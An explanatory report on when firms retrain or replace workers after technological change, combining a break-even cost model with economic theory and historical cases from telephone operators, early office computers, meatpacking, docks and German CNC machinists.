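# Retraining or Replacing Workers When Technology Changes Their Jobs

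## What it costs to retrain a worker and what it costs to replace one

New technology regularly changes what a job requires. Automatic exchanges took over the work of telephone operators, computer controls changed the work of machinists, and since late 2022 offices have adopted generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request. Each time, employers have had to choose between teaching their current workers the new skills and replacing them with people who already have those skills.

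Employers are often said to prefer hiring new workers to retraining the ones they have. The choice also affects people outside the firm. Peter Cappelli's *Why Do Employers Retrain At-Risk Workers?* (2004) points out that a firm that lays people off and hires others shifts the cost of restructuring onto the dismissed workers and whoever else in society supplies skills, while a firm that retrains bears the cost itself.

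In research on retraining and replacing workers, a skill mismatch is a difference between the skills workers have and the skills that their jobs, or vacant jobs, require. A routine job consists mostly of repetitive, prescribed tasks, such as typing in invoices. An abstract job consists mostly of analysis, judgement or coordination. A separation is any end to a worker's employment, whether by layoff, resignation or retirement. A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the employer cut the job or closed the workplace, not because of their own performance.

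To find out what happens to workers after they leave an employer, economists need matched employer–employee data, which link workers to their successive employers. Many then use difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If pay rose by 2% at firms that automated and by 5% at similar firms that did not, the estimated effect is a loss of three percentage points. The reliability of the estimate depends on how similar the two groups are.

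### What counts as retraining

Cappelli defines retraining as a decision to invest in the skills of workers who would otherwise risk losing their jobs. An older definition limited it to teaching fundamentally different skills. Cappelli objected that workers pick up new skills all the time, and that any line between ordinary and "fundamentally different" learning is arbitrary. His definition depends instead on what would happen to the worker without the training. Even a small skill gap can put a job at risk if the employer can easily hire someone without that gap.

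Tool training, unlike retraining, teaches workers a new tool for the job they already hold, as when an accountant whose job is safe learns a new spreadsheet program. Churning is the opposite of retraining. Employers lay off workers with old skills while hiring others who already have the new ones. Cappelli calls the choice between retraining and churning a "make or buy" decision, and employers have done both. About 36% of the US workplaces in a 1994 survey he analysed said they offered retraining to workers at risk.

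Business reports often define these terms differently. The World Economic Forum's *Towards a Reskilling Revolution*, written with the Boston Consulting Group, uses "upskilling" for learning that keeps someone in their current role and "reskilling" for learning that moves them to a completely new one. Under those definitions, a machinist who must master computer controls to stay employed is upskilling, which this report counts as retraining. Anyone comparing figures from different reports has to check which definitions each one uses.

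The costs depend on what happens to the worker's job. If the job survives but needs new skills, training covers only the part that changed, because the worker already knows the rest. If the job disappears but the firm has a different one open, training usually has to cover more, but the firm can still avoid dismissing one worker and recruiting another.

Sometimes the firm needs fewer people, so there is no job to retrain the worker for. Letting the worker go then costs the employer only severance pay, since it hires nobody. Retraining brings it no return, because the next employer will benefit from whatever the worker learns. Cappelli found that in 1994 only a few US union agreements, most prominently in the car industry, provided for retraining of this kind. The calculations that follow apply where there is a job to fill.

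### The break-even condition

Let T be the cost of training the current worker: course fees, instructors' time, and the wages the firm pays while the worker learns and produces little. Let R be the cost of replacement: severance pay, recruiting, the output the firm loses while the new hire learns the job, and any extra pay the new hire receives. Let p be the chance that the training succeeds.

A firm that replaces the worker at once spends R. A firm that retrains spends T for certain. With probability p the matter ends there. With probability 1 − p the worker does not master the job, and the firm has to replace them after all and spends R on top. The expected cost of retraining is therefore

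T + (1 − p)R

and retraining is cheaper when this sum is less than R. Subtracting (1 − p)R from both sides leaves the break-even condition:

T < pR

Retraining pays when p, the chance that it succeeds, is greater than T/R, the cost of training divided by the cost of replacing the worker. This assumes that the retrained worker and the new hire stay equally long and are equally productive once trained, and that the firm finds out that training has failed only after spending all of T.

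In this example with invented figures, a worker earns $50,000 a year. Replacing them would cost $10,000 in severance, $6,000 in recruiting, $9,000 in lost output while the new hire learns, and $10,000 in extra pay, because someone who already has the skill earns $2,500 a year more and will stay for four years. The total replacement cost, R, is $35,000. Retraining the current worker costs $21,000, and if it fails the firm must still pay to replace them. Retraining therefore breaks even at a 0.6 chance of success (21,000 / 35,000). If the firm puts the chance at 0.8, the expected cost of retraining is 21,000 + 0.2 × 35,000 = $28,000, which is $7,000 less than replacement. If it puts the chance at 0.5, the expected cost is $38,500, and replacement is cheaper.

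If a trial after the first third of the course reveals who will fail, the firm spends $7,000 on each worker and the remaining $14,000 only on those who will succeed. The break-even chance of success then drops from 60% to about 33%.

Unlike the other items, pay is partly under the employer's control. As Cappelli notes, the market sets the price of someone who can do the job, but the firm decides what to pay the people it retrains. It may pay them less for a while to recover the cost of training, or more if its pay scale rewards seniority. If the retrained worker's pay rises to the market wage, the $10,000 in extra pay for a new hire disappears and R falls to $25,000. The break-even chance of success then rises to 21,000 / 25,000, or 0.84. A firm that put the chance at 0.8 would retrain before the raise and replace after it, even though the worker and the course are the same.

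### Measured hiring costs

Surveys of Swiss and German employers provide a check on the example's invented figures. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) puts the average cost of filling a skilled vacancy in Switzerland at about 16 weeks of wages. On a salary of $50,000 that is roughly $15,400, close to the $15,000 the example allows for recruiting and lost output. The costs are divided differently, though. Searching for candidates accounted for only 21% of the Swiss total. Low initial output and formal instruction accounted for 53%, and colleagues interrupting their own work to help the newcomer accounted for 26%.

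*The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training* (Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues, 2024) found that hiring a skilled worker costs about a quarter of an annual salary in Switzerland and a third in Germany. The German survey asked managers how productive new hires were at the start and how long they took to become fully productive, and the researchers assumed a steady climb in between. By this method, a firm loses about four-fifths of a month's output on a hire who starts at 60% productivity and takes four months to reach 100%. These figures are managers' estimates and exclude severance pay, so the full cost of replacing a worker would be higher where dismissal is expensive.

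Replacing many workers at once costs more per person. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) reported that hiring in Switzerland cost an average of 10 to 17 weeks of wages, depending on the size of the firm, but that the cost of each additional hire rose with the number of hires, reaching up to 24 weeks. Multiplying the cost of filling one vacancy by the number of workers can therefore underestimate the cost of replacing a whole department.

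Some evidence suggests that employers weigh the cost of training against the cost of hiring. Aepli and colleagues found that in Switzerland a 10% rise in the cost of hiring skilled workers was associated with about 14% more apprentices. They used the tightness of local labour markets to separate the effect of hiring costs from other differences between firms. In Germany the effect was much smaller. Because apprentices are young people entering a trade, these results are only indirect evidence on whether firms keep their existing staff.

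The World Economic Forum's *Who Pays for the Reskilling Revolution?* (2019) applied the same kind of comparison to the whole US labour market. It compared the cost of courses and the output lost during them with the savings on severance, hiring and a newcomer's slow start, plus the firm's share of the worker's higher productivity after training. Of 1.4 million workers whose jobs were at risk, 95% could move to jobs that called for similar skills and paid more, at a total cost of about $34 billion. But employers could profitably retrain only about 350,000 of them, or 25%, and would find it cheaper to replace the rest.

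So most of these workers could have moved to another job, but for most of them T still exceeded what an employer would save. The model left out benefits that are hard to price, such as motivation and knowledge of the firm's history, so it somewhat favours replacement. Cappelli would add working relationships, which he treats as an investment that a firm destroys when it replaces people instead of retraining them.

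### Who pays for skills that other employers want

The retrained worker's pay rises to the market wage because other employers want the same skill. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of training on this point. In *Investment in Human Capital*, a chapter first published as an article in 1962, Becker (1994) divided what people learn at work into two kinds. General skills are as useful to other employers as to the present one. For example, a machinist trained by the army can work in steel or aircraft plants, and a doctor trained at one hospital can practise at another. Firm-specific skills, typically knowledge of how a particular organisation runs, are useful only or mainly at the present employer.

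In a fully competitive labour market, if general training raises a worker's output by $10,000 a year, it does so at every firm in the industry, so rival firms will offer the worker up to $10,000 more. The employer who paid for the training must match the offer or lose the worker, and gets no return either way. Becker concluded that a rational firm in such a market will not pay for general training. It may still provide the training, because workers will pay for it by accepting a lower wage while they learn. For example, a trainee who could produce $50,000 of output and whose training costs $10,000 would earn $40,000 that year.

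An employer that pays for training and then pays trained workers less than they could earn elsewhere will attract many trainees but keep few of them. Becker's example was the US military, which paid much of the cost of teaching skills useful in civilian jobs but did not match civilian pay. Re-enlistment was lowest among those with the most marketable skills. When Becker wrote, well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

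The break-even condition gives the same result. In Becker's frictionless market a firm finds a skilled replacement immediately and at no cost, so severance, recruiting and lost output are all zero, and competition removes the extra pay that would otherwise remain in R. R is then zero, and no positive T can be smaller than p times zero. In real labour markets, dismissing one person and settling in another costs money even when both would earn the same wage, which is why R in the example is still $25,000 after the raise. A firm can therefore sensibly retrain incumbents in skills that any competitor would value, because spending T both provides a skill and avoids a replacement. Becker's own account allows for this, since he classed hiring costs as a firm-specific investment whose value is lost when the employee leaves.

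Poaching is the older worry about the same market. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that firms would train too little because trained workers can leave for employers who spent nothing on them. Becker replied that firms lose money this way only if they pay for the training. Unlike an unpatented invention, which anyone may copy, a skill belongs to the person who has it, so workers have good reason to pay for their training and firms have good reason to charge them for it.

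The idea that workers can pay for their own training by accepting lower wages fits a young trainee better than a 45-year-old whose job is changing. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, name two obstacles. Workers who cannot borrow against later earnings find it hard to take a pay cut, and workers cannot easily hold an employer to a promise of training, because much of it consists of advice and practice that no court could measure. The first obstacle is especially hard for someone who needs their current salary to pay a mortgage. If neither the worker nor the employer can get the other to pay, worthwhile training may not happen.

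An employer that pays for retraining can raise the worker's pay to the market wage, or hold it down and risk losing the worker. Suppose the firm in the example keeps pay at the old level, which preserves the full R of $35,000, and one successful trainee in five immediately leaves for a better offer. Replacing someone who resigns costs $25,000, because no severance is due. Retraining then breaks even at a 0.70 chance of success, compared with 0.60 if no one is poached and 0.84 if the firm pays the market wage. Holding pay down is cheaper as long as fewer than two in five successful trainees leave.

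Outside candidates lack firm-specific skills, so a new hire needs training too. If the new skill in the example were wholly firm-specific, the firm would pay no market premium for the hire but would have to provide the same $21,000 course. Replacement would then cost 25,000 + 21,000 = $46,000, and the break-even chance would be about 0.46. According to Cappelli, theory alone does not settle whether a firm should teach such skills to newcomers or to its own redundant staff.

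Becker argued that firms and workers will share the cost of firm-specific training, since each loses if the other ends the job. The firm pays somewhat more than the worker could earn elsewhere, to discourage quitting, and somewhat less than the worker produces, to recover its share of the cost. Because workers produce more than they are paid, their output can fall somewhat in a downturn before the firm has a reason to dismiss them. A new technology that makes the specific skill worthless removes this protection. The worker is left only with knowledge that is still useful after the change, such as who the customers are and how the rest of the plant works.

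### Why firms pay for general skills anyway

Some firms pay for general training, although Becker predicted that they never would. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and take external exams, so most of what they learn is useful to any employer in the trade. In a 1991 survey that Acemoglu and Pischke use, an apprentice cost a German firm almost DM 30,000 a year and produced work worth about DM 12,000. They then recalculated on assumptions that favour Becker, leaving out the pay of part-time trainers and doubling the value of the apprentices' work. On those assumptions, firms with fewer than 500 employees gained from training apprentices, but larger firms still lost about DM 7,500 per apprentice each year. American temporary help agencies are a clearer example. They taught typing and computer skills to people who had no obligation to work for them afterwards, and they bore all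 the monetary costs.

Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation is that wages often rise by less than productivity when a worker gains skills, which they call a compressed wage structure. What matters most to the firm is whether training widens the gap between what a worker produces and what the worker earns. Three invented labour markets illustrate this. In each, a course raises a worker's output from $50,000 to $60,000 a year.

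| Labour market | Wage before and after training | Firm keeps before and after | Firm's gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | $50,000, then $60,000 | $0, then $0 | $0 |
| Wage always $5,000 below output | $45,000, then $55,000 | $5,000, then $5,000 | $0 |
| Compressed wages | $45,000, then $51,000 | $5,000, then $9,000 | $4,000 |

In the middle row, the firm makes money on every worker but has no reason to train, because it makes the same amount on a trained worker as on an untrained one. The course pays for itself only in the last row. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) gives the formal version, in which the firm's profit is (1 − q)(output − wage) − cost of training, where q is the chance that worker and firm separate before the returns come in. If the firm gains $4,000 a year for three years and q is 0.25, it would pay up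 to 0.75 × 12,000 = $9,000 for the course. The extra output over the three years is worth $30,000, so the firm alone won't fund many courses that would be worthwhile for worker and firm together.

Several ordinary features of labour markets hold wages back in this way. Looking for a new job takes time and money, which gives the present employer some bargaining power. Other firms cannot see a worker's ability or how much they have learned, so these firms offer too little. General skills are often worth more when combined with firm-specific ones. Knowing a piece of software, for example, is more useful to someone who also knows what their division is trying to do. Minimum wages and union pay scales raise the pay of the least skilled workers, so an employer can increase their output without increasing their pay by as much.

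Firms can have reason to pay for general training even when wages are not compressed relative to one another. Booth and Zoega (2004) argue in *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* that it is enough for training to widen the dollar gap between a worker's output and pay. If every worker earns four-fifths of their output, training that lifts output from $50,000 to $60,000 raises pay by the same 20%, and the firm's share grows from $10,000 to $12,000. On their account, firms have reason to pay for training in more cases than Acemoglu and Pischke had implied.

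The direct evidence is suggestive. Acemoglu and Pischke cite a survey of US employers in which the productivity growth that accompanied training was ten times the wage growth, although the employers also said the training would be valuable at other firms. The theory also implies that firms should pay for more training in countries where wages are more equal. In the mid-1980s, workers at the 90th percentile of wages earned about 5.6 times as much as those at the 10th in the United States, compared with about 2.3 times in Germany. Formal training reached 71.5% of young workers in Germany and 10.2% in the United States. Acemoglu and Pischke warn that the two countries collected these training figures differently, and another American survey gives 17%, but a large correction would still leave a gap.

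For a current worker at risk, wage compression affects the break-even condition through the pay item in R. If the firm can limit the retrained worker's raise to half the gap between their current pay and the market wage, a new hire still costs $5,000 more in pay over four years, which makes R $30,000 and the break-even chance 0.70.

### Time, age and short-lived skills

T depends mostly on how long the training takes. The $21,000 in the example equals about five months of the worker's salary, and each further month of paid learning adds about $4,200. One extra month raises the break-even chance from 0.6 to 0.72. A new hire also needs time to become competent, and R includes that delay, so the comparison depends on the difference between the two delays. Cappelli cites European case studies in which recruiting served employers better than retraining, partly because it delivered the new skills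 so much faster, even though those countries' restrictions on layoffs should have favoured retraining. The job moves in the World Economic Forum's model required up to two years of additional education and work experience on average. If a firm had to pay a $50,000 salary through two years of full-time study, T would be $100,000, and with an R of $35,000 retraining would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed.

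An employer has less time to recover the cost of retraining an older worker. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, reasoned that younger people have more incentive to train because they can collect the return over more years, and that this would hold even if age had no effect on the ability to learn. For an employer, $21,000 spread over 15 remaining years of work comes to $1,400 a year, but over three years it comes to $7,000 a year. If the worker retires after three years, the firm must then recruit a successor, so retraining has postponed most of the replacement cost instead of avoiding it. Severance that grows with years of service can favor retraining, because it makes dismissing an older worker expensive and so raises R. An employer who believes that older workers learn less well will also set p lower for them, but the shorter payback period counts against them even without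 that belief.

When a skill is useful for only one generation of technology, there is less time to recover the cost of teaching it to anyone. If the $4,000 yearly gain in the compressed labour market lasts one year instead of three, the most the firm will spend on the course falls from $9,000 to $3,000. Frequent changes of tools therefore discourage long courses of any kind. Becker worked out that they also make a worker's age matter less. If a skill is useful for only two years, a worker of 55 can collect the full return just as a worker of 25 can, and age makes no difference until the last two years before retirement. The case for passing over older workers is strongest when the new skill will last for decades.

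## Telephone exchanges, meatpacking and the first office computers, 1920 to 1975

Between 1920 and 1940 the American telephone company AT&T replaced most of its local operators with machines. Until then a caller asked an operator for a number, and she connected the lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. On a dial telephone, turning the dial moved switches at the exchange, so a local call no longer needed an operator. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that in 1920 operators made up about 2% of the female workforce and 4% of young, white, American-born working women, the group from which AT&T hired nearly all its operators.

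AT&T converted to dial service slowly across the country, reaching 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and finishing only in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the many other activities that AT&T had built around its operators, and to automatic switching being profitable only in larger markets. In any one town, though, the change was abrupt. The local company spent two or three years distributing dial telephones and preparing new numbers and directories, then moved the wires from the switchboard to the machines in a few minutes.

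### What happened to the operators

Towns switched to dial at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could separate the effect of the machines from everything else affecting working women between the wars. They dated the switches using AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on about 2,850 towns with up to 100,000 people, where a whole town usually changed at once. By 1940, 261 of these towns had switched, and the rest served as a comparison. Some of the timing was close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

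The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had chosen towns where young women's job prospects were already changing. Town size was by far the best predictor of whether and when a town switched, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for separate trends in larger and smaller towns. With that adjustment, young women's employment, marriage and schooling had moved in parallel in the switching and comparison towns before the switch. Controlling for expected local job growth did not change the results.

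Following individual women was harder, because most changed their surnames when they married and could not be matched between censuses by the usual methods. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had posted on the website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

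Most operators left the occupation within ten years, whether or not their town switched to dial. In towns that kept manual switchboards, roughly a quarter were still operators a decade later. The switch to dial lowered that share by about eight percentage points, or a third, and by 12 to 14 points among women who were over 25 at the start.

Very few of the women who lost operating jobs found other work in the telephone companies. The switch to dial raised their chance of holding a different job in the industry by only one percentage point. Dial exchanges needed technicians to maintain the equipment, but the companies gave almost all of those jobs to men.

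Women over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later, which accounts for more than half of the displacement in that age group. The effect was smaller and less certain for younger women. Former operators who still had jobs worked in occupations that paid 5% to 6% less than those of their counterparts in towns without dial. The census did not record individual wages until 1940, so this figure compares the typical pay of occupations and does not reflect cases where a woman earned less than was usual in her new one.

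A 1933 US Women's Bureau survey, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, followed 78 telephone operators in two cities for a year after automation displaced them. By the end of that year, the telephone company had taken back 18, some at exchanges in other cities, and 33 had found work in other industries, mostly in shops, in offices and at private switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

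Young women who reached working age after the switch fared better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately by 50% to 80%, yet the share of young women with jobs hardly changed. The estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval includes a fall as large as the loss of operating jobs. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. The older women in this group tended to take office jobs at similar pay, while those under 21 more often took restaurant jobs at lower pay.

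Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers the telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, and the other explanations they tested, such as cheaper telephone service, did not fit the evidence. But in the cities hit hardest by the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the switch to automatic exchanges.

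Telephone companies could not let their operator staff shrink before an exchange was automated, because a manual exchange had to connect every call until the switch. Afterward they needed only a fraction of the operators. Otherwise, high turnover might have let them avoid dismissals. AT&T's internal memoranda put operator turnover at up to 40% a year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose 64 of every 100 operators in two years and 78 in three, close to the 80% cut that AT&T's engineers forecast for large cities.

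### Clerks and the first office computers

Offices that bought computers in the 1950s could reduce their staff gradually because they moved work to the machine one task at a time. Edgar Weinberg of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics led a study of 20 private offices that had installed large computers between 1954 and 1956. Each machine sold for more than $1 million and took over routine work such as payrolls and customer billing. Weinberg (1960), in *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, reported that one insurer had needed four days to process 141,000 premium bills but could process 200,000 in two days with the computer.

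The study followed the employees of the units whose work was moved to the computer, from six months before the computer arrived to a year after. Eighteen of the offices supplied records on 2,808 people.

| Position one year after the computer arrived | All (2,808) | Under 45 (2,164) | 45 and over (644) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 53% | 49% | 68% |
| New position in the same unit | 20% | 21% | 14% |
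| Moved to another unit | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| No longer employed there | 15% | 18% | 7% |

The offices laid off nine of these people, all of them under 45. Employment in the affected units nevertheless fell by about a quarter. In all, 427 people left, 328 of them by resigning, and another 331 transferred to other units. Together they made up 27% of the original staff, enough to account for the whole reduction.

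Managers had time to arrange this, because nearly three years passed on average between the first study of whether a computer would pay and its normal use, including about 15 months of waiting for delivery. Meanwhile, many offices reduced hiring throughout the company. Some filled vacancies with temporary staff, often married women, so that permanent clerks could take those jobs later. One insurer moved young women, and men likely to be drafted, to the units that the computer would reach next, because it expected them to leave anyway. Most of the offices promised that nobody would lose a job because of the computer.

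Growth also helped. Total employment at the 17 offices with figures rose by 7% between December 1953 and December 1957, so there were usually vacancies elsewhere in the building. Clerical employment nationally rose by about 15% over the same years, and Weinberg took the gap as a sign that computers were slowing the growth of office jobs. If he was right, much of the harm fell on people whom these offices would otherwise have hired.

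The clerks who moved usually needed only brief instruction in new forms and procedures, because offices tried to give them work similar to what they had done before. Only one company ran a formal course to prepare affected clerks for other clerical work. It trained 18 of them for a week as keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards. In the break-even condition, T was very small, and each transfer also saved the cost of filling the vacancy from outside.

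The offices spent much more on training for the new computer jobs, but few of the affected clerks received it. The 20 offices employed 915 people to plan, program and operate the computers, and filled more than 80% of these jobs from their own staff. They sent the programmers on full courses that usually lasted four or five weeks, and paid their tuition and salaries. Only 52 of the 915, about 6%, came from the units whose work the computer had taken over, and most of those 52 had been administrators, accountants or tabulating-machine operators.

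Most of this was not retraining by Cappelli's definition, because few of the people who took the courses had been at risk of losing their jobs. An office with thousands of employees could pick the trainees most likely to succeed from anywhere in the building. Fourteen of the offices gave candidates aptitude tests, and psychologists at one large insurer tested more than 500 employees to fill about 100 jobs. Selecting trainees this way raises p for the firm, but it doesn't help a clerk whose work the machine now does.

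One insurer said it preferred its own employees because it wanted to preserve their chances of promotion and to have programmers who understood life insurance and the company's procedures. Knowledge of those procedures is firm-specific in Becker's sense. Experienced programmers were probably scarce too, since most of the people the offices hired from outside for computer work were trainees.

Older workers kept their jobs but seldom moved into the new ones. The typical programmer was a man aged 25 to 34 with some college education and a background in accounting or office procedures. Of the 644 affected employees aged 45 or over, six moved to the computer unit, compared with 46 of the 2,164 younger ones. Among those who stayed with their companies, 19% of the older group and 35% of the younger group had risen to a higher grade a year after the computer arrived. Weinberg noted that part of this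 gap was to be expected because many older clerks were already near the top of their scale.

Very few older employees got computer jobs, though those who did performed well. Becker's argument about the payback period explains little of this. A programming course took about five weeks, and even after the months of practice that followed, a clerk of 50 had some 15 years left to repay the training. Weinberg attributed the pattern to schooling, existing hiring habits, managers' opinions about older workers, and the older workers' own doubts about whether they could learn. Several offices sorted staff into "readily adaptable" and "less adaptable" and kept the familiar work for the less adaptable group.

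Seniority rules and company promises protected older clerks' pay and employment more than their status. One insurer moved a tabulating-machine operator with 23 years' service to a routine clerical job several grades lower, without cutting the operator's salary. Supervisors were also hard to place, and about 5% of supervisors in the affected units ended up doing routine clerical or machine work.

Weinberg acknowledged that the circumstances were favourable. The records end a year after each installation, the economy was growing for most of the period, and the affected units held only about 5% of the offices' staff. He had no comparison group, so he could not tell how many of the promotions and resignations would have happened without a computer. At the end of 1958, one company whose business had shrunk laid off some of the people whose work the computer had taken over, in order of seniority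 and with severance pay.

### Meatpacking plants and docks

A company cannot move workers to other jobs within it when their workplace closes and it has no vacancies nearby. The meatpacker Armour faced that problem when it modernised its operations and shut plants in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1959 it set up and funded a committee of company, union and neutral members to look for remedies. The committee also went into closing plants to help workers Armour was laying off, according to records described in SNAC, an online catalogue of archives. One neutral member was Clark Kerr, president of the University of California. Time's *It's Not What Is Done but How* presented his selection as a sign that American industry was meeting automation "in an enlightened way".

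When Armour closed a plant, it had no jobs there to retrain workers for, so the value of a course depended on whether other local employers would hire former meatpackers, and on what terms. The committee's research on this question included *Oklahoma City survey of former Armour workers, 1960-1961* (Wilcock and Franke, 1961), which covered unemployment, new jobs and economic circumstances among people who had worked at the plant there.

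On the docks, unions and governments instead obtained guarantees for the existing workforce. Dockworkers had loaded mixed cargo by hand, piece by piece. From the 1960s, shipping companies packed goods into standard metal containers that a crane could lift straight from ship to lorry, and ports needed far fewer men. Under a 1960 agreement on the US West Coast, the longshoremen's union gave up work rules that impeded machinery. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered longshoremen because of mechanization and paid into a fund that supported early retirement.

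British dockworkers had comparable protection from a statutory registration scheme and from later guarantees their unions negotiated. In *Off the Waterfront*, El-Sahli and Upward (2017) used linked census records to follow them for 40 years from the start of containerisation, which spread through British ports between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s. The guarantees protected the men from redundancy for almost 20 years. El-Sahli and Upward concluded that the dockworkers did "no worse" over the long run than other unskilled men.

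This was a modest success, because unskilled men in Britain generally did very badly from the 1970s onwards. Still, the technology had removed most of the dockworkers' work, and without protection they might have been expected to do worse than men whose jobs had changed less. The guarantees also hurt the old ports. El-Sahli and Upward link them to the growth of port activity in entirely new places.

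A job guarantee prevents the employer from replacing the worker, so the firm must find them something else to do, pay for training, or pay them while they have no work. Some office workers had weaker protection. At a railroad in Weinberg's study, a 1958 agreement covered clerks whom the computer displaced. If the company moved them, it could not cut their pay for up to five years, depending on length of service. If it laid them off, it owed them unemployment benefits for between six months and five years, or a lump sum. Such terms raise R, as does severance pay that grows with service.

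### The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962

By 1960 many American officials feared that machines were displacing workers faster than the economy could absorb them. The Department of Labor's history of the 1962 act cites a November 1960 memorandum entitled "What is Government's Role in Automation?" and another from January 1961 on measures against persistent unemployment. A 1961 Senate bill was titled the Vocational Retraining Act. The worry lasted several years, and in 1964 the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* hearings reprinted a report on the benefits and problems of automation by a presidential advisory committee on labor and management.

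Under the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, the federal government paid for courses and gave unemployed people an allowance to live on while they attended. The act's sponsors mainly wanted to help experienced workers whose skills had gone out of date. Firms that were cutting staff had no reason to pay to retrain these workers.

The act's purpose then changed as US unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.8% in 1966. Labour was in strong demand, and most experienced workers found jobs without a course, much as growing offices had found other work for their own clerks. Those who remained unemployed were more often young, poorly educated or Black, and many had never held a steady job. Within a few years the programme's administrators were directing most of its places to these groups, whom official documents called "disadvantaged". Most of the later trainees had not lost their jobs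 to machines, so their results are weak evidence on how well retraining serves workers who have.

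## Computer-controlled machine tools and job guarantees in the 1980s

Dial exchanges and office computers took over work that operators and clerks had done, but computer numerical control (CNC), which spread through metalworking in the 1980s, left most machinists' jobs in place and changed the skills they required. Retraining should be most attractive in such cases, because incumbent workers, those the firm already employs when the technology changes, still know the rest of the job.

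Machinists cut metal into precise parts such as cogs and screws. On manual machines, they did one process at a time. A lathe spins the metal against a cutting tool, a milling machine cuts it with a rotating tool, and a drill bores holes. The machinist set up each machine by hand and needed manual skill to cut accurately. A computer-controlled (CNC) machine combines several of these processes and runs them from a program. The operator writes the program, corrects its errors and changes the tools for each new part. This work was difficult until the late 1990s, and a small mistake in a program could halt production or damage the machine. Better design software then made programming easier.

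### German machinists after the 1987 training reform

Before 1987, apprentice machinists in Germany trained for three years and specialised in turning, milling or drilling on manual machines. A new national curriculum in 1987 extended training to three and a half years. It included at least eight weeks of CNC programming and 26 weeks on non-manual machines, and apprentices had to make a part on a CNC machine in their final exam. Firms could keep using the old curriculum for a short time, and 55% of the apprentices who started in 1987 still followed it. Many small firms had no CNC machines to spare for teaching, so they sent apprentices to training centres, some of them with government subsidies. The first graduates of the new course entered the labour market in 1991.

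Janssen and Mohrenweiser (2018), in *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change*, studied how the arrival of these graduates affected the people who had qualified just before them. They used social security records to follow 9,075 machinists who had finished the old apprenticeship between 1984 and 1989, and compared them with 10,846 metal mechanics, who assemble machines, gearboxes and motors and do not use CNC. The two groups had trained at the same firms and finished in the same years. Most were still in their twenties in 1991, and the records run to 2010.

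Until 1991 the two groups earned almost the same. The machinists then fell behind, and they had not caught up by 2010.

| Outcome for machinists after 1991 | Difference from mechanics |
|---|---|
| Daily wage | about 3.7% lower |
| Working in the trade they had trained for | 10 percentage points less likely |
| The same, among those still at the firm that trained them | 8 points less likely |
| Working in the metal industry | 4 points less likely |
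| Working in a low-wage service job | 2 points more likely |
| Holding a master craftsman's or technician's certificate | 5 points less likely |
| Unemployed at some time in a given year | up to 2 points more likely, but only in the first years |

The machinists' losses up to 2010, discounted at 5% a year, added up to about 70% of one year's earnings. Lower daily wages accounted for about 50% of a year's earnings, and time out of work accounted for the rest. If every year without recorded earnings counts as a year of zero pay, the total rises to about 90%. That is probably too high, because some of the people missing from the records had become self-employed or joined the civil service. Janssen and Mohrenweiser compare these figures with estimated losses of 171% to 250% of a year's earnings for American workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs.

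The machinists lost less because most of them stayed employed, often at the same firm. German law generally forbids employers to move workers to jobs with lower pay or less responsibility, but it does not protect their chances of a pay rise. A firm could therefore move a machinist to another job at the same wage and promote somebody else. The missing certificates fit this account, because a German worker usually needs one to become a foreman. Only about 16% of these machinists ever obtained one, so a fall of five percentage points is large.

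### Why more machinists did not learn CNC

Janssen and Mohrenweiser describe three ways a supply of trained graduates could hold older machinists back. Some machinists may have decided that learning CNC would not be worth the time and lost income. Employers may have stopped paying for CNC training once they could hire people who already had it. And firms may have bought CNC machines sooner because they could find people to run them.

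The employers' decision follows from the break-even condition, T < pR. In the invented example above, training (T) cost $21,000 and replacement (R) cost $35,000, including $10,000 in extra pay for a newcomer with a scarce skill and $6,000 for recruiting. Suppose the skill stops being scarce, so the firm offers no extra pay and spends only $3,000 on recruiting. R then falls to $22,000, and retraining pays only if its chance of success is above 95%, compared with 60% before. If the graduate also earns $1,000 a year less than the incumbent for four years, R falls to $18,000, and retraining loses money even if it is certain to work.

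A firm with a vacancy elsewhere can give the CNC job to a graduate and move the incumbent into the vacancy, which saves the $10,000 in severance and the cost of filling the other job. This is consistent with the finding that machinists who stayed at their original firm were less likely to stay in their trade.

The machinists had more to lose than their employers did. For a worker earning $50,000 a year, a loss of 70% of annual earnings is $35,000, and the course cost $21,000. A worker who thought the course had a better than 60% chance of preventing the whole loss would have gained by paying for it. But it cost about five months' salary, the benefit was spread over nearly 20 years, and Janssen and Mohrenweiser point out that young workers may have been unable to borrow against that benefit. CNC training also required an expensive machine, which few people could get to use without an employer's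 help.

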